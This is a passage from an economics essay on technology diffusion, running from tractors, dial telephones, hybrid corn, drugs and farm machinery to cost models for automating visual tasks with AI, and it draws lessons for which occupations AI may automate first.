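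Larger farms were still more likely to adopt tractors. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimated this effect jointly with the reverse one, in which adopting a tractor made farms larger. The reverse effect was smaller, but because of it, a simple comparison of large and small farms would exaggerate how much size encouraged adoption. By the paper's rough calculation, the average US farm in 1960 would have been 239 acres without the tractor instead of 297.

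They also point out that the spread of tractors affected the prices of horses and horse feed, which helps explain why farmers used both for decades. Similarly, if people who compete with AI accept lower pay, employers would save less by replacing them, and the later stages of automation could slow down.

Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* models tractor adoption without farm size. Farmers in the model can rent tractors by the hour in a perfect market, so small farms have no disadvantage. Given actual wages, prices and tractor quality from 1910 to 1960, the model reproduces the slow start and later rush of tractor adoption. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled during the 1940s. Farmers had little reason to replace horses until the extra labor that horses required became expensive.

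This weakens the case for thresholds in general. Pomfret regarded the slow start and later rush of reaper purchases as the main success of his model, but Manuelli and Seshadri get the same kind of curve without a threshold. To tell whether fixed costs held small users back, one has to know which users adopted and when, because the total number of machines in use can't show this.

### Big cities got the dial telephone first

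*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) covers the automation of telephone exchanges. In early exchanges, operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch to do this in 1889. AT&T, which dominated the US telephone business, opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last manual exchange in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California, where about 2,000 people lived.

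Feigenbaum and Gross dated cities' switch to dial service using AT&T records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, since local papers had to tell readers when to start dialing. They matched the dates to census data for nearly 3,000 cities. The cities that switched earliest in the AT&T era were by far the largest.

| City's first dial exchange | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|
| 1921–25 | 116,820 |
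| 1926–30 | 43,870 |
| 1931–35 | 18,410 |
| 1936–40 | 9,140 |
| None by April 1940 | 4,060 |

By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. After controlling for population, the share of young women who worked, a rough measure of how hard it was to hire operators, made no detectable difference to adoption.

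Size predicts the order of adoption much better for telephone exchanges than for reapers. One reason is that towns couldn't share a switch the way neighbors shared a reaper, because the equipment was installed in a building and served the lines that ran into it.

The other reason is that the savings grew faster than the city did. With Q subscribers, an exchange must be able to make Q(Q − 1)/2 different connections. A city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. In a small town, one operator could connect a local call on her own. In a large city, she usually had to pass it to a second operator and sometimes a third, and all of them had to know more exchanges and reach more of the switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore assume that the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections. If automation cuts the cost per connection from c to c′, the saving is roughly

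(c − c′) × Q²/2

A city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much. In the timing formula from the previous section, the delay depends on the logarithm of the savings, so a smaller city's extra wait is twice what it would be if savings were proportional to subscribers. If costs halve every year, a city a tenth the size would wait 6.6 years longer instead of 3.3.

The squared relationship is an assumption and probably overstates how fast costs grew. Between 1902 and 1917, before AT&T had any dial exchanges of its own in service, the number of US telephones grew almost fivefold while the industry's workforce grew a little more than threefold. These national totals mix big cities with many new small exchanges, so they don't disprove the assumption, but they show that more telephones did not always mean more staff per telephone. For most occupations, the savings from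 AI should rise roughly in proportion to the number of workers. An occupation's size would then have less effect on how early it is automated than a city's size had on how early it got dial exchanges.

The first users of mechanical switching were independent telephone companies, many of them in rural areas where it was hard to provide service around the clock. They don't fit the pattern of large users adopting first. A village with only a few calls a night still needs someone awake at the switchboard. The threshold model assumes that labor can be bought in whatever quantity the work requires. When it can't, a small user may gain more from a machine than its size suggests.

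### Why the largest user waited thirty years

AT&T was not among the first to automate, despite its scale. It had money, its own equipment factory and more operators than anyone else. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up over half of its workforce.

Part of the delay was technical, since AT&T's trials in the early 1900s found that automatic equipment offered no real savings. But Feigenbaum and Gross stress how much of the business depended on the operator. She timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who were lost. Telephones had no dials, and numbers in large cities began with the name of an exchange, which nobody could dial until AT&T added letters to the dial so that callers could spell the start of the name. Each changeover also meant rewiring the exchange, replacing telephones and directories, and teaching the whole town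 to dial. Regulators had to approve any change in prices.

Feigenbaum and Gross capture this problem in a small model. A firm has n activities, each of which combines a task of its own with one central task, such as switching calls. Automating a task lowers an activity's cost by α/2, and doing both of its tasks the same way, by hand or by machine, lowers it by a further β. Take α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, and let an activity cost 1 before any of these reductions:

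- With everything done by hand, each activity costs 0.7.
- With only the central task automated, it costs 0.8.
- With everything automated, it costs 0.3.

Automating the central task alone makes the firm worse off, even if the machine is free. Automating everything would more than halve its running costs, but the firm must pay for n + 1 changes instead of one. In general, automating only the central task can be profitable only if α/2 is greater than β, so a firm may do nothing for years and then change everything at once. Demirer, Horton and colleagues found that AI is more likely to take on a step when it also does the neighboring steps, which is consistent with this pattern.

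AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly does not seem to explain why it was slow. Regulators let it earn a return on its capital, which if anything encouraged it to buy equipment, and state-run telephone services took about as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. In Australia, the same change lasted from 1912 to 1991. The interdependence of tasks is a plausible and well-documented explanation for AT&T's delay, but with only one company to study, it is hard to say how many of the thirty years it accounts for.

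### What an AI system's users can and can't share

An AI system is far easier to share than a reaper. Thousands of firms can run copies of the same model at once, whereas farmers who shared a reaper had to take turns and haul it between farms. Employer size should therefore matter much less for AI adoption than city size did for dial telephones.

Sharing spreads only the costs that users have in common, though. AT&T could design a switch once for the whole country, and it developed a standard procedure for changing over a town. Small towns still waited because each one needed its own equipment and wiring. Firms that buy an AI system likewise have to connect it to their records, rearrange the work around it and decide who checks the results. Standard software can make these steps cheaper, but each customer still has to pay for them.

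An occupation's national wage bill could therefore overstate its risk of early automation if its workers are spread across many small employers. Suppose two occupations have equal wage bills and cost the same to train for, but one is concentrated in a few hundred large firms and the other is spread across a hundred thousand small ones. A developer would have the same reason to build either system if every employer were certain to buy it. In practice the large firms could more easily cover the cost of reorganizing, so the first occupation would probably be automated sooner. Bookkeepers, whose jobs are spread across many industries, may be better protected than their $74 billion wage bill suggests.

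## Seeds, drugs and inventions: do developers serve large markets first?

An AI developer has to decide what to build, whereas a farmer buying a reaper chose among existing machines. The developer is more like a seed company deciding which part of the country to breed corn for. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, worked out how American seed companies made that decision in the 1930s and 1940s.

### A new hybrid for every region

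Breeders produce hybrid corn by inbreeding several strains for years and then crossing them. A hybrid yields about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn, but only where it suits the local growing season and pests. Donald Jones, at an experiment station in Connecticut, proposed a practical way of crossing the strains in 1918, but breeders still had to develop suitable hybrids for each area. Griliches therefore called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". He thought that developing a hybrid from scratch would have cost about the same anywhere, while potential sales varied enormously. This is close to the case in which every occupation has the same training cost F, so the order of automation depends on the annual margin S.

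He had yearly figures for the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in 31 states and in 132 smaller areas called crop reporting districts. Almost everywhere the share followed an S-shaped curve, so he fitted a logistic function to each place:

P = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share planted with hybrids in year t, K is the ceiling at which it levels off, b sets how fast it rises, and a moves the curve earlier or later. He found K by trying values on graph paper. With K known, he could rearrange the equation into a straight line, ln[P/(K − P)] = a + bt, and estimate a and b by least squares. He dated the arrival of good commercial hybrids to when the curve reached 10% of its ceiling, at t = (−2.2 − a)/b.

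| State | Reached 10% of its ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Nebraska | 1939 | 7.1 | 97% |
| Texas | 1944 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.8 | 80% |

Hybrids arrived in different districts between 1935, in parts of Iowa and Illinois, and 1949, in parts of Alabama. Nobody sold hybrids suited to the South until the mid-1940s, so Georgia's farmers could hardly have started using them in 1936. Once they could, they also switched more slowly than Iowa's farmers. Low use of AI in an occupation could likewise mean that its workers are reluctant, or that no developer has built a system that can do their job.

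### Dense markets and near neighbors

Griliches explained the arrival dates mainly with two variables: market density, and the date on which hybrids first reached an adjoining area.

Market density is the share of an area's farmland that would eventually grow hybrid corn. It stands in for the size of the market, but it also affects the cost of selling. In the Corn Belt, salesmen who called on individual farmers sold almost 90% of the seed. Farms in the South grew too little corn to justify a visit, so farmers there had to go to a store. Selling costs may likewise further protect occupations scattered among small employers from automation.

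The date when hybrid corn reached a neighboring district corresponds to transfer between occupations. A company that had already bred corn for one district could often use the same hybrid next door, or at least some of its parent strains, and could extend its existing sales network. Stokey (2021), in *Technology diffusion*, interprets the neighbor's date as a measure of lower research costs. Hybrids spread faster from east to west than from north to south, because places at the same latitude have growing seasons of similar length.

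Griliches divided the country into twelve broad growing regions. Those with an extra 10% of their farmland in corn got hybrid corn about a year earlier, holding constant the date a neighboring region got it. Each year of delay in the neighboring region was associated with a delay of about 0.9 years. The estimate for the share of farmland in corn is imprecise, at slightly less than twice its standard error.

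Density predicts the arrival date much less well at a finer scale. Among the 132 districts, its correlation with the arrival date is −0.55, but this falls to −0.08 once the neighbor's date is held constant. The correlation is −0.90 when Griliches pools districts that got hybrids in the same year, but pooling by the outcome averages away the districts that don't fit. Density falls fairly steadily with distance from the Corn Belt, so companies that sought out the best markets would have reached districts in nearly the same order as companies that simply spread outward from Iowa. Griliches also noted that the neighbor's date may partly measure market size, since a company entering a district would also consider demand in the surrounding area.

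The exceptions are more informative. The key research took place in New York and Connecticut, but commercial development began in the Corn Belt, where far more farmers would buy the seed. Southeastern Pennsylvania had more corn than the districts around it and got hybrids before they did. One Florida district also got hybrids before its neighbors, though its market was no denser. Griliches credited a single breeder at the state's experiment station, and hybrids did not spread outward from that district as they did from Pennsylvania. Executives of the major seed companies also told him that market size was one of the main things they considered.

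Griliches also measured transfer more directly, by the share of Corn Belt strains in the pedigrees of each state's recommended hybrids. This share has a correlation of −0.89 with the arrival date, compared with −0.44 for density. The pedigrees date from 1956, after hybrids had spread, so nobody could have used them to forecast arrival dates. Even so, hybrid corn suggests that a ranking of occupations by wage bill could be badly wrong if it ignores how similar each occupation is to work that AI already does.

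### Aging patients and new drugs

Studies of market size usually face reverse causation, because a good product enlarges its own market. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), avoided this by using the aging of the US population. As the baby boomers moved from youth into middle age, the potential market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for those that middle-aged people use, regardless of progress in drug research.

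They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and calculated each category's potential market as

M = Σ (share of income that an age group spends on the category × that group's total income)

The spending shares come from surveys in the late 1990s and stay fixed, so M changes only when the population or its income does. Acemoglu and Linn compared each category with itself across five-year periods from 1970 to 2000, allowing for changes common to all categories. A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 3.8% more new non-generic drugs and 3.5% more drugs with a new active ingredient. When they measured the market by population alone, both figures exceeded 5%.

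These responses look too large because they are measured against the potential market. Actual drug use rose by about 4% for every 1% rise in the potential market, so the number of new drugs was roughly proportional to the actual market. Acemoglu and Linn also checked the size of the effect against the cost of developing a drug. Their estimate implies that when the market for an average drug category grows by 2.5%, developers introduce about one more drug. That growth is worth roughly $1.5 billion in sales over fifteen years, and a new drug cost about $800 million to develop, so one more drug is plausible.

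These estimates are less secure than they first appear. If small categories get the same weight as large ones, the effect on all new drugs falls to 1.8% and is no longer statistically significant. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues found a much weaker response, about 0.25% more new drugs for a 1% larger market. At that rate, a market ten times as large would attract only 1.8 times as many new drugs, compared with ten times as many if the response were proportional.

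Counting drugs also doesn't show which patients waited longest for a first treatment, because many new drugs compete with existing ones. For workers, when the first adequate AI system arrives matters more than how many rival systems follow.

Market size seems to have redirected research more than it increased the total. When Acemoglu and Linn stopped controlling for changes common to all categories, the estimated response to market size fell from 3.8% to 0.2%, although other trends may explain part of the difference. A drop would be expected if companies had a limited number of researchers and moved them toward growing markets. AI developers with too few engineers would similarly have to automate some occupations before others.

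Basic science may not respond to market size. *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) found no effect of market size on biomedical research in the decade after Medicare Part D extended prescription drug coverage for older Americans. AI may have a similar division between pretraining, which serves every occupation, and adapting a model to particular work.

### When farm workers became scarce

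From 1942 to 1964, the Bracero program brought Mexican workers to US farms for seasonal jobs. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) uses the end of the program to study how a labor shortage affects invention. In theory, a shortage could reduce invention, because a tool that makes each worker more productive has fewer potential users, or increase it, because a machine that replaces workers becomes more valuable.

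San measured the foreign share of seasonal labor in 16 crops for 1964. It ranged from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce. He then found 2,563 US harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985 whose text named at least one of the crops. After the program ended, each additional percentage point of foreign labor was associated with 3.3% more patents. A crop whose foreign share was one standard deviation higher (about 16 points) gained 71% more, or nearly three extra patents a year.

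The crops had followed similar trends before 1965. Patenting rose within a few years, so some of the machines were probably already close to ready, but it stayed high for at least fifteen years. The increase was concentrated in tasks where machines could replace the most labor. There was a large increase in patents for harvesting, which took about half of the working hours, but none in patents for working the soil, which took about 15%.

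Crops worth more also had more patents on average, but this correlation could have other causes. The labor shortage is better evidence because a crop's reliance on foreign workers was not significantly correlated with the size of its market or its output per worker. San also found no relationship between the exposure of similar crops, counting crops as similar if many patents mentioned both. Adjusting for this similarity barely changed the estimate.

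Rising wages don't seem to explain why inventors responded. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel found no detectable rise in farm wages or in the employment of US farm workers after the bracero program ended. They attribute this partly to farmers adopting machines and changing crops. If the foreign workers left and pay didn't rise, the wage bill of the most affected crops probably fell just as inventors became more interested in them. A forecast based on current wage bills would have wrongly predicted less interest. A harvester's value to a grower depends on what it would cost to get the crop in without one, which can be far more than last year's wages if there is nobody to hire.

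The inventions didn't make up for the lost labor, at least for landowners. Farm values fell in the counties that had relied most on the program and stayed lower for years.

### When wages rise

Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, studied the effect of pay more directly. They classified machinery patents as automation if they belonged to technical categories in which patents often mention terms such as robots and numerical control. Their sample covers 3,236 firms between 1997 and 2011.

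Machine builders sell to customers in many countries, so the relevant wages are those their customers pay. Hémous and colleagues used where each firm had sought patents in earlier years to estimate its exposure to 41 countries, then averaged those countries' wages, weighted by that exposure. They could then compare two firms in the same country, one selling mainly to Germany and the other mainly to the United States, as wages in those markets diverged.

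A 1% rise in the wages of low-skilled workers led to 2 to 5% more automation patents two years later. Other machinery patents by the same firms didn't respond, so it's unlikely that their customers were simply growing and buying more of everything. Higher wages for skilled workers reduced automation patents by a similar amount, presumably because customers need skilled people to run the machines. The results also hold when policy changes labor costs. After Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003–2005, which economists credit with lowering labor costs, foreign firms that depended more on the German market produced fewer automation inventions.

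### Headcount, pay and scarcity in the break-even formula

As with fast food cooks, a running cost makes pay matter more than headcount to the developer. With the earlier figures per worker (pay of $60,000, a charge of $3,600 and a running cost of $1,200), a 1% increase in the number of workers raises the annual margin by 1%, while a 1% increase in pay raises it by 1.5%.

Two occupations with the same wage bill can therefore be worth different amounts to a developer. Suppose one has 100,000 workers earning $60,000 and the other has 200,000 earning $30,000, so both have a wage bill of $6 billion. With the same shares and running cost, the first brings in $240 million a year and the second $120 million.

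Scarcity of workers matters when an employer can't hire at the going wage, because the system then saves more than the wage it replaces. The formula has no separate term for scarcity, but a forecaster could look for it in vacancies that employers can't fill, which wage statistics don't record.

### How AI differs from corn, drugs and harvesters

Evidence from seeds and drugs will overstate the importance of market size if AI training transfers widely between occupations. A better base model might reduce the training still needed for hundreds of occupations at once, including small ones that no developer would have chosen to serve. Hybrid corn never changed the length of Alabama's growing season, so the differences between growing regions stayed fixed. Drug development has no equivalent of a better base model, because each drug has to go through its own trials.

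Research on machinery is also a poor guide to which workers' pay matters for AI automation. The machines that Hémous and colleagues studied mostly replace low-skilled workers and rely on skilled ones, while AI can take over skilled work. A University of Zurich press release, *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, reports that the researchers want more research on how rising high-skill wages affect technologies such as AI. Until that research is done, their negative result for skilled wages shouldn't be applied to lawyers or programmers.

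San also raises the possibility that automation will slow as displaced workers push wages down. In the timing model, this effect is weak as long as training costs fall quickly. In the $60,000 example, a 10% fall in pay cuts the developer's margin by 15%, which delays automation by about three months if training costs halve every year. Even if pay fell by half, the delay would be only two years.

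## What it costs to automate visual tasks

Many firms that want AI have to decide whether to build a system for their own staff, without the national market over which a drug company can spread its costs. Two cost models estimate the break-even scale for each task, both for a single firm and for a national market. Both models cover computer vision, because researchers have studied the cost of reaching a given accuracy more closely for image recognition than for most other work.

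Svanberg, Li and colleagues made the first estimate of this kind in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024). In March 2026, Li and a team that included four members of the original group published a model in which firms can also automate part of a task. Both models compare what an employer pays people to do a task with what an AI system would cost. This is the earlier break-even condition, with the employer keeping the whole saving.

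### Pricing one task in a bakery

Svanberg and colleagues started from the nearly 20,000 tasks in O*NET and hand-picked 414 that an image-recognition system could do in US businesses outside farming. These include interpreting an X-ray but not operating the X-ray machine. They left out driving and flying, which need far more than image recognition. At least one of the 414 tasks appears in 36% of jobs, but together the tasks account for only 1.6% of total pay because they are usually a small part of the job.

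To value a task, the model divides a worker's pay among the tasks in the job according to O*NET's importance ratings. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery whose bakers check that the ingredients haven't spoiled. By this measure, the checks make up about 6% of a baker's job, so a bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 a year each pays about $14,000 a year for them. A camera and a trained vision model might be able to do the checking, but they would cost far more.

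Over a system's five-year life, the cost is

engineering + images + training + present value of (maintenance + fresh images + retraining + running)

A system becomes less accurate as products and surroundings change, so it needs new images and retraining. The base case assumes retraining once a year, a 5% interest rate, and computing costs that fall 22% a year.

For every task, the system costs $1.765 million to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over five years, this engineering cost comes to about $2.87 million in present value. Automating the ingredient checks would save $2,880 a year per baker, so a firm would need about 220 bakers to cover the engineering cost alone.

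The cost of images depends on how accurate the system has to be. Svanberg and colleagues asked people familiar with each task how often a worker could make mistakes before the employer gave the work to someone else. The answers implied a required accuracy of 92% on average. They converted accuracy into a number of labeled images using a formula based on *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems* (Thompson, Fleming and colleagues, 2024). The number of images is proportional to the error rate raised to the power of −8.3, so halving the errors by going from 92% to 96% accuracy requires about 320 times as many images.

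Running the system costs very little by comparison. The model includes one hour of graphics processor time, at about 40 cents, for every hour of human work replaced, which comes to $240 a year for the bakery. *An interpretable approach to automating the assessment of biofouling in video footage* (2025) describes a real inspection system with a similar hourly cost. It looks for marine growth on ships' hulls and processes an hour of video in about 25 minutes on a processor that rents for $1 an hour, which comes to about 42 cents per hour of video.

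### 23%, 49% or 88%

If every firm has to build its own systems, the vision tasks worth automating account for 23% of the pay for all vision tasks, or about 0.4% of all pay in US businesses. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. A firm as big as Walmart would still leave 15% of it to people.

Svanberg and colleagues also considered a minimal system with free images, free computing and two engineers instead of ten. Building it costs $165,000, maintaining it costs $122,840 a year, and the share worth automating rises to 49%. The bakery would still be much too small, because it would need about 55 bakers to justify even this reduced engineering cost.

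If a single system could do each task for the entire economy, the share would be 88%. Most of the increase comes from sharing a system within an industry, which doesn't require a developer to sell the same one to both bakeries and hospitals.

### Why costs must fall exponentially

The most a firm could justify spending to automate a task ranges from less than $1,000 to more than $100 million, depending on headcount, pay and the task's share of the job.

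Suppose a system costs $2 million. If the cost falls to $1 million, firms will also automate the tasks worth between $1 million and $2 million to them. They will automate the tasks worth between $500,000 and $1 million only if the cost halves again. If the tasks in each range account for a similar amount of pay, each halving adds about the same number of percentage points to the share of pay automated, so the cost must fall exponentially for that share to rise at a steady rate.

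The results fit this pattern closely. Doubling the value of an AI system, which has much the same effect as halving its cost, raises the share worth automating from 23% to 30%. In a simulation where costs halve every year from 2022, the share reaches 50% in 2026, which is again a gain of about seven points per halving. The gains eventually shrink, and some tasks still aren't worth automating in 2042, after twenty halvings. If costs fall by only 10% a year, the share is still below 50% in 2042.

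This differs from the sudden rush to buy reapers in Ontario, where many farms were of similar size. The value of vision tasks varies so much between firms that a steady fall in cost never makes automation worthwhile for a large group of them at once.

Automation may still begin with a rush, because firms haven't yet automated everything that is already profitable to automate. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the team, therefore predicts a disruptive first phase and a slower second one. In the simulation where costs halve every year, automation at its peak replaces tasks that account for 6 to 8% of all pay for vision tasks annually. For comparison, US private employers eliminated about 11% of jobs a year from 2017 to 2019 and created slightly more than that.

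### How much work a less accurate system saves

Svanberg and colleagues consider only systems that match a human worker's accuracy. Li and colleagues let the firm choose a less accurate system and keep people to do the rest of the work. For this they need to know how much labor such a system would save, and they calculate it using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a worker has to sort images into categories that occur with probabilities p, the entropy of the task is

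H = −Σ p × ln(p)

With n equally likely categories, this equals ln(n). Suppose an inspector has to decide which of eight equally likely faults a part has. The entropy is ln(8), or 2.08, which corresponds to three yes-or-no questions. An AI system that narrows the possibilities to two leaves an entropy of ln(2), or 0.69, which corresponds to one question. It has therefore done two-thirds of the work. In general, the share of labor saved is

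r = (H_task − H_AI) ÷ (H_task − H_required)

H_AI is the uncertainty left after the AI system has done its share of the task, and H_required is the most uncertainty the employer can tolerate in the finished work.

The evidence for this measure comes from psychology experiments, beginning in the 1950s, in which people's reaction times rose linearly with the entropy of the choice. But reacting to a signal is much simpler than inspecting a part. An inspector who receives a shortlist of two faults may still have to examine the whole part, so the system would save less than two-thirds of the inspection time. Li and colleagues cite a large experiment with radiologists in which AI predictions did not always improve diagnoses, because the radiologists had to combine them with what they knew about the patient.

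### The rising price of accuracy

To find out what accuracy costs, Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 different settings, varying the number of images, the size of the model and the number of categories. They fitted the results to a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used in training it:

H_AI = e^k × (α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + G)

D is the number of images, T is the number of training steps, and M is the model's size, measured in parameters (its adjustable numbers). The other letters are constants, most of which depend on the number of categories. Each fraction shrinks as its input grows, but more and more slowly.

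| | Smaller system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Parameters | 250,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Labor saved with 2 categories | 80% | 91% |
| Labor saved with 500 categories | 35% | 75% |

Training the larger system takes about 100 times as much computing, since the amount of computing depends on the number of steps multiplied by the number of parameters. For a task with two categories, such as deciding whether a product is defective, the extra computing saves only another 11% of the labor.

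Suppose this work costs a firm $1 million a year. The larger system would save it $107,000 a year more than the smaller one, or about $490,000 more over five years. If the extra images and computing cost more than that, the firm's cheapest choice is to use the smaller system and keep people for the remaining fifth of the work. A firm with ten times as much of this work would save an extra $4.9 million over five years and would be more likely to buy the larger system.

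Many tasks also involve several separate judgments. A truck inspection might include 20 yes-or-no checks, such as whether there is enough oil. In the model, the firm collects images and trains a separate system for each check. Each system also has to be more accurate than the inspection as a whole. If the firm accepts mistakes in 5% of inspections, each check can be wrong only about 0.25% of the time.

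OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the number of judgments and categories in each task, and five researchers reviewed its answers. The required accuracy came from a 2023 survey of 3,778 people. The respondents, whom Li and colleagues call domain experts, were online survey panel members who had at least two years of work experience and said they were familiar with the occupation.

In the model, if every firm builds its own systems, work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for visual tasks is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of this and full automation for the other 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are tiny.

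### Is partial automation here to stay?

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run choice, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their firm-level results support this, but their results for shared systems mostly don't. If one system serves the whole economy, the tasks worth automating account for 99.6% of the pay for visual work, and full automation makes up 95.8 percentage points of that. A developer that can spread the cost over every employer has good reason to pay for the last few percent of accuracy.

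Even partial automation may leave people little to do. When one system serves an industry group, such as all the firms in one branch of manufacturing, automation takes over an average of 93.4% of the visual work in partly automated tasks.

The conclusion also depends on the model's assumption that the costs of labor, data and computing stay the same. If training gets cheaper, each firm will want a more accurate system. Some firms might still stop short of full automation, since the last gains in accuracy would remain the most expensive, but people would do less of the work.

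The case for lasting partial automation is stronger for complex tasks. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks such as identifying species, which can involve more than 250 categories. With a separate system for each industry group, AI would take over only about 6% of their working time. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on visual tasks with far fewer categories, and AI would take over nearly all of it. Screeners would still do the non-visual three-quarters of their job. So even if AI fully automates each visual task, people may keep working alongside it for a long time because their jobs include many other kinds of tasks.

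### Why the two estimates differ

Giving firms the option of partial automation should make more tasks worth automating. But the share at the firm level is less than half of what it was in the 2024 model, because Li and colleagues also changed several of the inputs:

| | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | $1.765 million, plus $242,840 a year | $2.14 million, plus $295,000 a year |
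| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year |
| Required accuracy | The worst that an employer would accept | What workers typically achieve |
| Jobs within a firm | About ten occupations per workplace, all the same size | The same mix of occupations as the whole industry |
| Share worth automating by single firms | 23% | 10.8% |
| Share if one system serves the economy | 88% | 99.6% |

The first three changes make systems more expensive, and the fourth makes them less useful to each firm by spreading its staff over more occupations. For example, in an industry where inspectors are 1% of the workforce, if a firm with 500 employees at one site has any inspectors, the 2024 model assigns it 50 and the 2026 model assigns it five. Neither team had data on the mix of jobs in individual firms, so this important part of the firm-level estimates is largely guesswork.

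These changes matter much less for a system that serves the whole economy, because a few million dollars of engineering is small compared with a national wage bill. The cost of high accuracy matters more, and it rises less steeply in the newer model. In the 2024 formula, halving the errors takes about 320 times as many images. In the newer model's two-category example, four times as many images and 100 times as much computing cut the remaining human work by more than half. Errors and remaining work are different measures, but the difference between the models is large enough to explain why more tasks become worth automating at national scale.

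The firm-level result is therefore sensitive to assumptions that are hard to check. In both models, though, sharing a system makes most visual work worth automating.

### Checking the costs

The engineering cost comes from a single IBM project to build a demand forecasting system, not a vision system, and applying it to all 414 tasks ignores how much projects vary. *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (2023) describes a team at Purdue University, mostly undergraduates supervised by Google engineers, that rebuilt seven vision models for about $15,000 each. These costs are a lower bound, because the students were reproducing published designs and didn't have to fit a system into a company's operations. Even so, they suggest that building the model can be a small part of a million-dollar project, and that much of the rest is spent adapting it to the customer.

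Even when Svanberg and colleagues cut the engineering cost by 80%, the overall share worth automating rose to 33% at most. But using the same cost for every task does affect the order of automation. If the largest part of the training cost never varies, the order will depend mostly on the size of the savings, almost by construction. The models therefore aren't independent evidence that wage bills matter more than codifiability.

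Prices have also changed since 2022 and 2023. In *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?*, Al-Hamadani (2025) estimated the cost of a system that locates 100 kinds of object in photographs. Labeling 10,000 images, with about three objects in each, costs $10,800, and training and hardware add $816. The total includes only $300 for engineering, so it leaves out most of what IBM's customer paid for. Still, it makes the bare-bones scenario, which assumes free images and computing, look fairly realistic for tasks that need only about 90% accuracy. For those tasks, 49% may be a better estimate than 23%.

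Al-Hamadani also compared this system with renting Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, a general model that needs no extra training, for $0.00025 an image. Renting was cheaper below about 55 million images, but the rented model was right 68.5% of the time and the trained one 91.2%. A bakery that photographed its ingredients 1,000 times a day would pay about $91 a year to rent the model. At that price, the obstacles for a small firm are accuracy and the trouble of setting up the system, no longer the cost of training.

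Estimates for very accurate systems are less reliable, because none of the systems behind the 2024 formula was more than 95% accurate. About 40% of the vision tasks need higher accuracy, so Svanberg and colleagues had to extend the curve beyond the data for those tasks. They tried two other published curves and found no substantial change in the firm-level result. But all these curves describe the methods of their time. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) estimated that reducing errors on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, to 5% would take at least 100,000 times more computing if trends at the time continued. It also noted that, in theory, doubling performance requires only about 16 times as much computing, far less than deep learning was using. Better methods could therefore make high accuracy much cheaper than either cost model assumes.

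Both models probably overstate what firms save, for the same reason that early tractors saved corn growers so little. A bakery with five bakers would free up less than a third of one job, so it could cut its payroll only by reducing someone's hours. Importance ratings are also a poor guide to how long a task takes, since checking for spoiled flour can be vital but take a few seconds.

### Selling one system to many firms

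The 88% and 99.6% figures assume that every employer adopts the shared system. Svanberg and colleagues doubt this will happen soon. They cite a sales blog's estimate that sellers of business software may close as few as 20% of deals, and they expect resistance from managers and workers. In their simulation, the scale over which a system can spread its costs grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 20% a year, shared systems lead to a lot of automation within a decade, while at 5% the same change takes several decades.

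Firms may also refuse to share the images that a developer needs. One manufacturer in the team's case studies wanted a system to identify broken parts from customers' photographs. It had designed the parts itself, so outside developers were unlikely to have pictures of them. A system trained for one employer may not work for another, even when O*NET describes their tasks in the same words. Reading X-rays for broken bones and ultrasound scans for cancer both involve interpreting medical images, but a system that can do one may be useless for the other.

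Some firms have overcome these obstacles. NavTech built a shared tool for classifying diamonds, and Nvidia organized a collaboration on self-driving cars that includes sharing data. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell language models to anyone at a set price per use, although industry-specific services are still generally unavailable.

Price could also limit adoption. Brookings notes that the 88% figure depends on sellers keeping prices competitive, but high fixed costs can leave a market with only one seller. If that seller charged nearly as much as the wages its system would replace, employers would have little reason to switch.

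### When the size of the employer matters

When firms build their own systems, the number of people doing a task in one firm matters more than the number doing it nationwide. Suppose one occupation has 10,000 workers in groups of five, like the bakers, and another has 1,000 workers at two large employers. Suppose also that all of them earn what the bakers earn and that the task makes up the same 6% of their work. If engineering is the only cost counted, both large employers would automate the task and none of the small ones would, so the smaller occupation would be automated first.

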